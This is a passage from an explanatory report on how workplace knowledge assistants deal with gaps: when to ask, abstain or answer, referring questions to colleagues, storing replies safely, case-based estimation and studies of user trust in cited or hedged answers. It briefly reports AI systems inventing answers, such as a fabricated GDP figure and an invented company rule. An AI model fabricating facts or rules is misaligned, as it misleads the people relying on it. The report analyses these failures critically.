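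The fixed rules made the system ask users many more questions, but some of the rules measure the wrong thing. One has the system ask when the retrieved passages conflict, and it measures conflict by the distance between their embeddings. If two passages were identical except that one granted ten weeks of leave and the other twelve, their embeddings would be nearly the same and the rule would detect no conflict. Another rule scores how vague a question is using five signs, such as having four words or fewer, an unclear pronoun or no name, and has the system ask only if the score is above 0.45. "How many weeks of parental leave do I get at full pay?" shows one or perhaps two of these signs, so it would score 0.4 at most and this rule would not trigger a question.

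Baidya concludes that developers can't instil this judgement with prompts or rules and have to train it into the model. An experiment with one small model can't support such a broad claim. In Mohammadi's pilot, a single instruction stopped most unsupported claims by Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Baidya's model.

### What training added

Baidya then trained Mistral 7B to make the choice. The examples came from four public collections, which cover government policies, conversations about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine two articles, and confidentiality agreements. A program turned their texts into a knowledge graph, a network of names joined by relations, with placeholders for missing facts. For each question, the model receives the lists of known and missing facts and the matching part of the graph, then writes four short steps of reasoning followed by its decision.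 Baidya trained the model on 9,000 examples and tested it on 5,218 others.

An action's F1 score is high only if the model chooses it in most of the cases where it should and rarely in the others. The trained model's F1 score was 71.2 per cent for answering, 63.4 for abstaining and 32.6 for asking. Its average was 55.6, compared with 35.3 for the fixed rules.

That comparison is biased in favour of the trained model. The two systems answered different sets of questions, and Baidya used the correct decisions when preparing the trained model's input. For three of the four collections, GPT-4o mini had filled in the list of missing facts and was instructed to leave it empty whenever the correct action was to answer. The graph's placeholders were added to questions where the correct action was to ask. The model could have learned to rely on these clues without judging the question. A working assistant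 won't have them, because nobody knows the correct action in advance.

Baidya also removed 14,386 examples in which the model should have answered even though the graph contained nothing on the question. By the paper's figures, these were nearly half of all the examples that called for an answer. In the remaining test questions, answering was never correct when the graph was empty, so a model could learn never to answer in that situation without causing any errors on the test. On real enquiries, the same habit might keep it from answering almost half of the questions it could have answered.

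The paper's abstract also reports that the hallucination rate fell from 42.7 to 33.8 per cent, but the fixed rules achieved the lower rate, and there is no such figure for the trained model.

### Why asking remained the weakest choice

Even with the hints in its input, the trained model was poor at deciding when to ask, perhaps partly because of the labels in its training data. In one example from QuAC, the collection of conversations about Wikipedia articles, a user asks how an album sold, and the reply labelled correct asks the user to specify the album's sales performance, which is what the user wanted to know. Baidya treated QuAC's marks for a follow-up as signs that the assistant should ask a question, but in QuAC they encourage the person asking to pursue the topic, and the current question may already have a complete answer.

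The trained model's questions were all well formed, but users couldn't necessarily answer them. The better examples come from the government policies. When asked "Am I eligible for the pension plan?", the model named two missing facts, the type of employment and the years of service, and asked about the first. This is a sensible question, but the user will also have to give her years of service before she learns whether she is eligible.

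The model did badly in conversations, which is a problem because an assistant that asks a question must be able to use the reply. It chose the correct action for 78.4 per cent of single questions but only 25.6 per cent of those with earlier turns, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. Baidya blames a limit of 512 tokens, which often cut off the earlier turns, but has not yet tested a longer limit.

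In another published error, the graph included Iceland's location and nickname but not its GDP. When given a question about the GDP, the model proceeded to answer, and the part of the system that writes answers invented a figure. In a further case, a contract settled whether the receiving party could share confidential information with employees, but the model responded with a request for more details because of a placeholder left over from a different question about the same text.

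### Finding the one fact that matters

An assistant that decides to ask must also choose a useful question. Suppose an employee qualifies for longer leave if she either has two years' service and a full-time post or is adopting a child. If she works part-time, her start date doesn't matter, and the assistant should ask only whether she is adopting.

Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) tested whether models can identify what to ask for, using *QuestBench*, a set of problems from Google DeepMind that each lack exactly one necessary fact. The model is given a list of questions and must choose the one that would supply the missing fact. The leading models of early 2025 did well on school mathematics, whether in words or as equations, but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete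 version of the same problem. On planning problems, they also tended not to choose "not sure" when the list offered it.

Those models are old, and staff rules are usually simpler than logic puzzles. But *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that models still commonly failed to ask at all in 2026.

### Answer Garden

Asking the user will not produce a rule that the company has never written down. Mark Ackerman and Thomas Malone of MIT proposed a solution in 1990 with Answer Garden, a program for help desks and similar services, where many questions recur and some are new. Users answered a branching series of diagnostic questions to find a stored answer. If there was none, the program sent the question to a suitable expert. The expert's reply went to the user and was also stored for others to find. The first version covered the X Window System, software that displays windows on a screen.

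Ackerman later studied how software developers used Answer Garden. They found it easier to ask questions because they didn't have to reveal to a colleague that they didn't know something. But the experts' answers were sometimes too long or assumed the wrong level of knowledge. A successor, Answer Garden 2, sent questions first to people close to the user, and to more distant experts only if those people couldn't help. Nearby colleagues are more likely to know the circumstances behind a question.

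### Agents that consult a colleague today

Current products use much the same loop, with a language model in place of the diagnostic questions. bbvch-ai's *Company Knowledge Agent*, from a developer in Switzerland, first searches the company's documents and checks whether the passages it finds are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it tells the user and asks whether it may consult an expert. If the user agrees, a second agent posts the question to a colleague on Slack or Teams. The first agent then writes an answer from the colleague's reply, and the second stores the reply so that the company's assistant can use it next time.

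This is product documentation, so it describes how the agent is meant to work, not how well it works. According to bbvch-ai, the agent gradually needs the human less often. That is plausible, but referrals would also fall if the agent reused old replies where they don't apply.

The agent consults a colleague only when its sufficiency check fails. According to the documentation, the agent will guess if the check is too lenient and forward trivial questions if it is too strict. A lenient check is most likely to accept a passage that is closely related to the question but doesn't answer it. For example, if the check accepts the passage about Germany as sufficient for a question about Poland, the agent won't refer the question to the personnel department.

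The opposite error, asking for information the records already contain, is less obviously harmful, but it can leave the company with two conflicting versions of a rule. Suppose the Polish rule is in an annex that the search misses. The agent asks a colleague, who copies the number of weeks from the annex, and the reply is stored. When the company changes the annex, the stored reply will be out of date.

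Under the documented procedure, the agent asks for the user's consent but not for missing details about her. If an employee leaves out her start date, the agent could therefore message the personnel department even though she could have supplied the date herself. An agent that can contact both the user and the department should ask her first, then include her reply if it still needs to forward the question.

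Zendesk, which sells customer service software, lets companies choose what its advanced AI agent does when it can't help a customer. By default, the agent tells the customer that it can't answer if it finds no relevant information. A company can have the agent ask after each answer whether the customer is satisfied, and respond to those who aren't with another search, a clarifying question or a transfer to a member of staff. The agent can also count failed searches, and in Zendesk's example it transfers the customer to a member of staff after the third.

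### Rules on reaching a person

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule to make it easier for customers to get from an automated system to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The mayor's administration says the rule is the first of its kind in the country. Companies would have to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and provide a single step, such as a button, for reaching a person. If no one is available, the company would have to explain how to get human help.

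Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) quotes a further prohibition, under which a company could not offer customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their inquiries or answering them with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". An invented rule like Cursor's is certainly erroneous, but it is less clear whether one such reply would violate the prohibition.

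The proposal would not cover the Kraków employee's questions even if she worked in New York. It defines customer service as help from a merchant to a consumer, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Airlines and national banks would also be exempt because they come under federal jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law, as cited in Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), though National Law Review treats the question of banks as unresolved. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation within two years.

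According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, companies would also have to count each year how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count matters because a company that records only whether a conversation reached its staff can't tell a customer who gave up from a satisfied one. An organisation could usefully collect both figures for a staff assistant too.

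The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). California already has a law, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer who asks for a person, or they can book a call back within one business day. A company that misses the 15 minutes still complies if it made a reasonable effort, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

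Access to a person doesn't guarantee an answer. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that representatives will solve customers' problems if they must follow a script or lack authority, according to National Law Review. Similarly, if a company has no Polish leave rule, an officer who can only look things up will find the same gap as the assistant. The question has to go to someone with the authority to decide.

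### How one employee's exception becomes a rule

A correct decision can still cause errors later if the agent stores it. Suppose the employee in Kraków recently moved from Berlin, and her manager promised she would keep her German leave terms. The agent forwards her question about leave on a Polish contract to a personnel officer, who knows about the promise and replies "Sixteen weeks, as agreed". The agent passes this on and saves it with her question.

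Three months later, a colleague who has always worked in Kraków asks how many weeks she gets on her Polish contract. The saved question matches hers almost word for word, so it scores higher than any handbook passage. The saved text also passes the sufficiency check because it gives a number of weeks for a Polish contract. The agent tells her she gets sixteen weeks and cites the personnel department.

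Without the saved reply, the agent would have found no rule and asked the officer, the one person who could correct the mistake. Instead, it uses the reply, and the officer never sees the question. Neither the similarity score nor the model's consistency is likely to reveal the error. The words "as agreed" might have made a careful reader suspicious, but a model can easily drop them when it rewrites the reply, as models dropped "most" in Mohammadi's pilot.

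The error can also persist after the company fills the gap in its records. If the company later adds a twelve-week rule for Polish contracts to its handbook, the assistant may still use the saved reply because it resembles the next question more closely than the new rule does.

### What to store with a reply

bbvch-ai recommends that the agent that stores replies and the one that uses them share a namespace, a separate section of the memory. A company could use a namespace for each country to keep Polish replies away from German staff. But this would not have helped the colleague in Kraków, who belongs to the same country as the exception. Each reply needs its own details:

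| Detail | The exception | A general answer |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The personnel officer, and the manager who made the promise | The head of personnel, who may set the rule |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Scope | This employee only | Everyone on a Polish contract |
| Expiry | The end of her leave | 3 September 2026, or earlier if the handbook gains a rule |

The name and position of the person who replied show who made the decision and whether they had the authority to make it for others. The agent can also contact that person if the reply doesn't quite cover a later question. The date lets a program compare the reply with newer documents, though a newer document should take precedence only if it covers the same people.

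Recording the answer's scope would have prevented the mistake, and the best time to do so is when the officer replies. The agent could ask whether the answer applies to everyone on a Polish contract or only to this employee, with a button for each. The fictional firm in *CHAP* already lets its personnel team choose among three replies, so this would add only one more click. If the officer doesn't choose, the agent should treat the answer as applying to one person. The company then loses some reusable answers and has to consult the officer again, but this does far less harm than promising leave to the wrong people.

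The program should filter stored replies by scope and expiry date before it searches, which can keep a reply meant for one employee out of everyone else's results. Adding "this employee only" to the stored text works only if the model follows that instruction. For a personal exception, it is safer still to store the reply in the employee's file instead of the shared memory. This also protects her privacy, since her question may mention an illness or a pregnancy, and her consent to consult a colleague doesn't obviously cover showing the reply to others.

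An expiry date on a stored reply is useful even when nobody expects the rule to change. When the date arrives, the agent can send the reply to its author, or to whoever now holds that position, and ask whether it still applies. Until someone confirms it, the agent should treat the question as unanswered. If the reply turns out to be a general rule, the personnel department should add it to the handbook and delete the stored copy, so it has only one text to update.

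## Adapting the solution of a similar past case

Sometimes neither the user nor a colleague can supply the missing information because it doesn't exist yet. If a company plans to move an office of 80 desks next spring, nobody knows how many days the move will take. But the company may have reports on earlier moves, and an assistant can estimate the time by taking how long an earlier move took and adjusting it to fit the new one.

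The method is called case-based reasoning. An early system, CYRUS, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale University, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) set out what became the standard description of the method.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza divide the work into four steps:

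| Step | What the program or its users do | In the office move |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find the most similar past case | Find the report on a move of 60 desks |
| Reuse | Take over its solution, with changes if necessary | Change "seven days" to a figure for 80 desks |
| Revise | Test the solution and repair it if it fails | Ask the removal firm, or see how long the move takes |
| Retain | Store what is worth keeping | Add a report on the new move |

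An ordinary staff assistant retrieves a passage and repeats what it contains. This is the simplest kind of reuse, and it works when the differences between the cases don't matter. When they do, a program can adapt the old solution or repeat the method that produced it. For the move, repeating the method would mean redoing the earlier planner's calculation of van loads and working hours with the new numbers, which is possible only if the report explains how the planner reached the figure.

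Companies were using such systems by 1990. General Dynamics, a shipbuilder, had written a program of fixed rules for choosing and adjusting the valves in ships' pipelines, but the rules were brittle and hard to maintain. The company replaced the rules with a store of past cases. In less than a year the new system handled 20,000 problems that standard procedures did not cover. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the system cost about 10 per cent less than the old manual procedures and saved $240,000.

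People still did much of the work in most of these systems. Watson and Marir report in their review, *Case-Based Reasoning*, that many tools only retrieved and reused cases and left any revision to the people who managed the records. They did not consider this a weakness.

### A score for similar cases

To find the most similar case, a program can compare the recorded features one by one and weight each by its importance. Watson and Marir describe this as a weighted sum. Divided by the total weight, so that it runs from 0 to 1, it is:

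similarity = Σ wᵢ × sim(nᵢ, pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here nᵢ and pᵢ are the values of feature i in the new and past cases, sim is the similarity of those two values on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the feature's weight.

Suppose the company records the number of desks (weight 5), the distance (weight 3) and the crew size (weight 2) for each move. For desks, sim is 1 − (difference / 100).

| | New move | Move A | Move B |
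|---|---|---|---|
| Desks | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Distance | 3 km | 3 km | 3 km |
| Crew | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Similarity to the new move | | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Working days | unknown | 5 | 7 |

For move B, the calculation is (5 × 0.8 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.90. The result depends on the weights, and Watson and Marir say that choosing them is the biggest problem with this approach. Some programs adjust the weights from experience, strengthening a feature's link to a case that led to a good solution and weakening it after a failure.

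### Nine days for 80 desks

Copying the solution of move B would give seven days, which is probably too few. Move B had 20 more desks than move A and took two days longer, so the reports suggest adding two days for another 20 desks:

days = 7 + (80 − 60) × (7 − 5) / (60 − 40) = 9

This estimate assumes that extra desks continue to add time at the same rate. Moves A and B can't confirm that, because a straight line fits any two points, and 80 desks is more than either move involved. A report on a third move, of 100 desks, would test the assumption.

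The estimate also assumes that everything else affecting the time is the same in the new move as in the old ones, including things the reports leave out.

### The lift that nobody recorded

Now suppose the new building's landlord lets movers use the lift only at weekends. Neither report mentions a lift, because in both earlier moves the crew could use one every day and nobody thought this worth recording.

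If a lift is available every day, a move that takes nine working days and starts on a Monday ends on the eleventh calendar day. If the lift is available only on Saturdays and Sundays, and the crew needs it on all nine days, the move starts on a Saturday and ends on the Saturday four weeks later, the 29th day.

Move B still scores 0.90 because the formula adds up only the features on the company's list, and lift access isn't one of them. Changing the weights can't help, because the formula has no term for it. A new building with a lift available all week would get the same score. A small distance therefore means only that two cases are alike in the features someone chose to record. An embedding of the old report has the same limit, since it represents only what the report's author wrote.

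The company could add lift access to its list and fill in the old cases from memory. With a weight of 5 for lift access, move B's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The lower score shows that the old move differs in an important way, but not how many days to add. Moves A and B had the same lift access, so comparing them can't show its effect. To work out the number of days, the assistant needs general knowledge, in this case that a weekend has two days. Many early systems combined cases with such knowledge. CASEY, which diagnosed heart disease, used a model of causes and effects when its past cases did not give a correct solution.

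A language model can probably do the calendar arithmetic once it has been given the restriction. To learn of the restriction, an assistant could borrow an idea from PROTOS, another early system that Aamodt and Plaza describe. When a user entered a feature that PROTOS did not recognise, it asked the user to explain how the feature related to its existing knowledge. Similarly, if an employee mentions the weekend lift, the assistant could tell her that no earlier report covers lift access and ask whether the crew depends on it. If she doesn't mention it, perhaps because she hasn't heard about the restriction, the assistant can only list lift access among its assumptions.

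### Learning adaptation rules from pairs of cases

The rule "two more days for 20 more desks" came from comparing two moves by hand. In 1996 researchers published a method that automates this. Their program compares pairs of past cases and turns each comparison into an adaptation rule, which links the difference between the two problems to the difference between their solutions. When a new problem differs from the retrieved case in a way that one of these rules covers, the program applies that rule. The researchers tested the method on property valuation.

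Rules for adapting a past solution can come from comparing past cases. For example, if two flats are alike except that one has a second bedroom and is worth €30,000 more, the rule is to add €30,000 for a second bedroom. A company doesn't have to write such rules itself, and even a small collection supplies many comparisons, since a hundred cases form 4,950 pairs.

These rules can also be wrong when the records leave something out. If the more expensive flat overlooks a park and the records do not include views, the rule attributes the whole €30,000 to the bedroom. Averaging over many pairs helps if small flats have park views as often as large ones, but the average will also be wrong if mostly large flats have them. No number of pairs can show the effect of something that was the same in every past case, as lift access was in moves A and B.

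Adaptation was the hardest part of the method for a long time. McDonnell (2006) wrote in a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin that nobody had found a generally applicable way to do it, because each field and task had its own characteristics.

### Why the most similar case may be hard to adapt

Suppose the company finds a third report, on move C, in which 30 desks were moved into a building where the lift could be used only at weekends. The move took four days, spread over two weekends. Move C scores 0.75 on the three original features and ranks last, but it is the easiest case to adapt because it differs from the new move only in the number of desks, and the company has a rule for that. Adding five days for the 50 extra desks gives nine days of weekend work, with no separate adjustment for the lift.

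In their 1994 report *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, Smyth and Keane measured how often similarity leads to the wrong choice. Their system, Déjà Vu, wrote control programs for the vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. It adapted old programs using small pieces of code that each made one kind of change, such as raising a vehicle's speed. Other parts dealt with side effects. For instance, a faster vehicle uses more fuel, so the new program might need a refuelling stop.

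Smyth and Keane also used this knowledge of possible changes during the search. Déjà Vu first discarded past programs it could not adapt to the new task. Then it estimated how much work adapting each of the others would take, including repairs for side effects, and chose the one that needed the least.

The researchers compared Déjà Vu's search with an ordinary similarity search on 45 new tasks. When all 45 stored programs came from one factory layout, the similarity search found the most adaptable program for 70 per cent of the tasks. With 120 programs from eight layouts, it did so for only 12 per cent. It tended to select programs from the same layout as the new task, because these named the same vehicles and tracks, although programs from other layouts were often easier to change. Déjà Vu's search found the most adaptable program every time, but this is weaker evidence if the researchers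 identified that program with the same adaptation knowledge that guided the search. Speed is a more independent measure. In another test, with 100 stored programs, the version that searched by similarity took between two and three times as long to solve the same 45 tasks.

The experiments concern industrial software, so a company can't use the 12 per cent figure to estimate how often a search would pick the wrong office move. But the cause of the errors could easily occur in its records. A report on an earlier move out of the same building could score well just because it shares the address, department and staff names with the new enquiry.

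### How Memento chooses cases and combines them with a language model

A language model can adapt a text without anyone having written a rule for the change. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this in an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. GPT-4.1 plans how to answer a question by breaking it into smaller tasks, and a second model carries out the plan. The program then stores the question, the plan and whether the answer was right as a case. For a new question, it adds a few past cases, including some that failed, to the planner's prompt, without changing either model.

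Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of choosing cases. The first uses the usual similarity between embeddings. The second uses a small neural network, trained on earlier successes and failures, to estimate Q, the chance that a case will lead to a right answer to the new question. Like Déjà Vu, the second method ranks cases by their likely usefulness, but it learns usefulness from results and doesn't need a list of possible changes.

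The formula for combining the cases with the language model is:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

In this formula, s is the new question, M is the collection of stored cases, c is one of those cases and a is a possible plan. The program picks case c with probability μ, and the language model then writes plan a with probability p. Multiplying μ by p and adding the results for all cases gives π, the overall probability of plan a.

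Suppose there are two cases. With one in its prompt, the model writes a good plan 90 per cent of the time, and with the other, 40 per cent. If the program picks each case half the time, the chance of a good plan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The learned version instead favours cases with a high Q:

μ(c) = exp(Q(c) / α) / Σ exp(Q(c′) / α)

The sum runs over all stored cases, and α sets how often the program tries the less promising ones. If there are two cases, with Q values of 0.9 and 0.4, and α is 0.5, the program picks the better case 73 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of a good plan to about 77 per cent. In practice, Memento uses a simpler method and puts all the cases with the highest Q in one prompt.

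The probabilities μ always add up to 1, so the formula assumes that the program will use some case, even when none applies. If every stored case is a poor guide, the chance of a good plan can't exceed the chance that the best of them gives. A company that built its assistant this way would need a separate check for questions that no past case resembles.

### What Memento's results show

Zhou and colleagues tested Memento on unfamiliar questions by filling its memory with cases from four public question sets and then asking it questions from three others. Giving the planner four past cases raised scores on those three sets by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

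The new questions differed from the stored ones in style and content, but all seven sets contain general-knowledge questions, none of them about an organisation's own rules or past projects. The stored questions probably helped by showing how to tackle a new one, for example by finding out who directed a film before looking up where that person was born. The answer to an old question would seldom help with a new one.

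The learned choice of cases added little. In an experiment on all seven sets, the agent stored more cases over five rounds. In the fifth round it scored 85.44 per cent with the learned choice, 84.85 with plain similarity and 84.47 with no cases at all. The version without cases had also improved by nearly six points since the first round, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the cases.

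A separate comparison found a larger benefit. Another model judged that the agent's answers matched the correct ones 72.2 per cent of the time without past cases, 77.9 per cent with one case in the prompt, 78.5 per cent with four and 78.1 per cent with 32. Most of the gain came from the first case, which suggests that a few well-chosen reports may be as useful to a company as a large collection.

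Memento also requires a record of whether each past plan worked. The question sets provide the right answers immediately, but a company learns how long a move takes only after the move is finished.

### Lessons in place of cases

Other recent systems draw general lessons from past cases and give those lessons to the model. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, sort the lessons into four groups: background facts, warnings from failures, methods that have worked, and an easy-to-hard order for presenting past cases. If an output contains badly formatted data, for example, the system might store advice to recheck the format of each field.

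They tested this on six kinds of AI engineering task, such as diagnosing faults in a model's training, with 15 trials of each. The system got the highest score, 4.0, on every kind of task and met the success criteria in every trial. The best of four simpler methods averaged between 1.3 and 3.8, depending on the task. The difference was largest on the most open-ended task, planning a platform on which several agents make scientific discoveries.

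These results are limited evidence about new problems, because the lessons came from the same six kinds of task and the trials only reworded requests about the same six cases. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the success to covering more of the points that earned marks. When they gave the lessons to a new agent, it also scored 4.0 throughout, but on the same six tasks. One task involved a company assistant that searches documents with restricted access, but the agent had to analyse that system's problems and propose repairs, not answer employees' questions.

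The system in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) stores whole cases instead, keeping only those that pass a quality filter. Each case contains a description of the problem, the program that solved it and a record of how well the program performed. Stocker tested the system in two public data science competitions, with four runs in each. In one, accuracy was 81.5 per cent with past cases and 81.0 per cent without. In the other, the version without past cases made the larger improvement. All the cases came from earlier attempts at the same competition, so Stocker has yet to test whether they help with a different one.

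Stocker also describes MARS, an agent that compares its latest solution with its best so far and writes down a lesson from the difference. This closely resembles learning adaptation rules from pairs of cases, except that the rule is written as a sentence. Of the lessons the agent applied, 63 per cent came from a line of attempts other than the current one.

A lesson is shorter than a case and easier to apply, but it may leave out the conditions under which it was true. For example, "Allow two extra days for every 20 desks" does not mention the buildings where the company learned it. If the assistant keeps the reports on moves A and B, somebody can at least look up the addresses and ask about the lifts. A company that stores lessons should therefore link each one to the cases it came from.

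### Estimates can be adapted, but entitlements cannot

How long a move takes depends on factors such as the number of desks, the size of the crew and access to the lift. These factors affect different moves in much the same way, so the difference between two past moves is evidence about how long a third will take.

Parental leave on Polish contracts depends on what the company has decided, so a program can't establish it by taking the fourteen-week midpoint between the German and British rules. The company might follow the legal minimum in Poland, copy the German rule or have no policy. Even if ten other countries all had sixteen weeks, sixteen would be likely in Poland but not certain.

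The employee in Kraków can use an estimate of twelve to sixteen weeks for rough planning, provided the assistant labels it as a guess. Telling the employee "you get fourteen weeks" would be a fabrication, even if the arithmetic behind it were reasonable.

Past decisions can still help the person who has to make a new one. Aamodt and Plaza describe HYPO, an early legal program that used precedents to develop arguments for both sides of a dispute rather than produce a single answer. An assistant could similarly forward the employee's question to the personnel department with the German and British rules attached, and point out which features of the Polish contract resemble each.

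Questions that need an estimate and questions that need a rule can look alike, because the answer to both is a number. Anyone can count the days a move takes, but the weeks of leave a person may take depend on a document or a decision. An assistant can therefore answer "How long does the department take to approve leave?" with an estimate, but it needs a rule to answer "How long may I be away?"

Some questions require the assistant both to adapt a past case and to find a missing fact. The estimate for the office move depends on the landlord's rule about the lift, which the assistant can't infer from the rules in other buildings. It can adapt the number of days from a past move, but it has to look up the lift rule or ask for it.

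### What a marked estimate should include

A good reply about the move might read: "The move should take about nine working days. I found no report on a move of 80 desks, but moves of 40 and 60 desks took five and seven days. I assumed that further desks add time at the same rate and that the crew can use the lift every day."

An employee who knows about the weekend restriction will see that the estimate doesn't apply. If the reply were only "about nine days", she would have no reason to connect it with the lift. A range such as "eight to ten days" would not help either, because it might allow for small differences between moves but not for a move that ends on the 29th day.

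The assistant should also keep its estimate separate from the reports on completed moves. Aamodt and Plaza recommend that a system mark a stored solution as untested until the result is known. Otherwise the assistant might use its own guess of nine days as evidence for the next estimate.

When the move is over, the company should record lift access as well as the number of days. Without the lift record, a program comparing this move (80 desks in 29 calendar days) with move B (60 desks in nine) would calculate that each extra desk adds a day. It would then estimate 49 days for an office of 100 desks, even in a building where the lift runs all week.

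## What users can tell from the answer: experiments on sources and stated doubt

If the assistant wrongly tells the employee in Kraków that she gets sixteen weeks at full pay, she is the last person who can catch the mistake before she plans her leave around it. She has only the reply to judge by, perhaps with an explanation and a link to the handbook. Researchers have tested how well people use such clues to tell right answers from wrong ones.

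### How explanations and sources affect trust

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 American adults answer eight yes-or-no questions each in 2024. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly. Participants got help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, or both.

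| Participants who gave Theta's answer as their own, in per cent | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones.

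The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. At these rates, sources alone lead to more correct final answers if the assistant is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, and sources with an explanation do better above that. People might behave differently with a more accurate assistant, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Many participants therefore missed or ignored an error they could have found with simple arithmetic.

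Other studies also found that explanations did little to help people recognise wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who at first disagreed with the AI often switched to its answer after reading a text explanation. They did so in 76.7 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference.

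### Few people open the sources

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but opened none. Opening a source seems to help, but most people who did so still answered incorrectly, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful people open more sources.

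Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at only about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. The study was small and tested the systems as they were in July 2025.

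Citations can increase trust even when nobody reads them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but trusted them less when they checked the citations.

Checking may not have caused the lower trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who relied on the underlying evidence also trusted the AI less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If people mainly check answers that already look suspicious, the employee in Kraków may not open the link, because sixteen weeks is a plausible allowance.

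### Wording, length and stated doubt

An assistant can also express doubt in the reply itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers notice such wording. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, according to the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025). The 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from their internal probabilities and not shown to participants.

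Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence separated the two better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, readers tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

Another 179 of the participants saw explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain, and also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

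Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the models' accuracy were closer to the truth. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, so no reader had used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

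Recognising a doubtful answer did not help participants find the right one. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions. An employee who gets a doubtful answer can ask the personnel department instead of guessing.

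Matching the wording to the model's confidence would not help if the model is confident but wrong, since a reply based on the German passage may well begin "I am sure". A statement about the records, such as "The passages I found do not mention Polish contracts", would be more useful because it gives her a specific gap to ask about.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested notes of this kind. Crowd workers compared a well-sourced answer with one that came from the model's memory or covered only part of the subject. They judged the well-sourced answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. When truthful notes were added to the same answers, such as a warning that one had no traceable source, that number rose to 165. Some workers still preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or easier to act on. An employee could similarly prefer "sixteen weeks" to an honest reply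 that gives no number.

The study included only 21 workers, who saw the two answers side by side. An employee who receives a single reply has nothing to compare it with, so the notes may help her less.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

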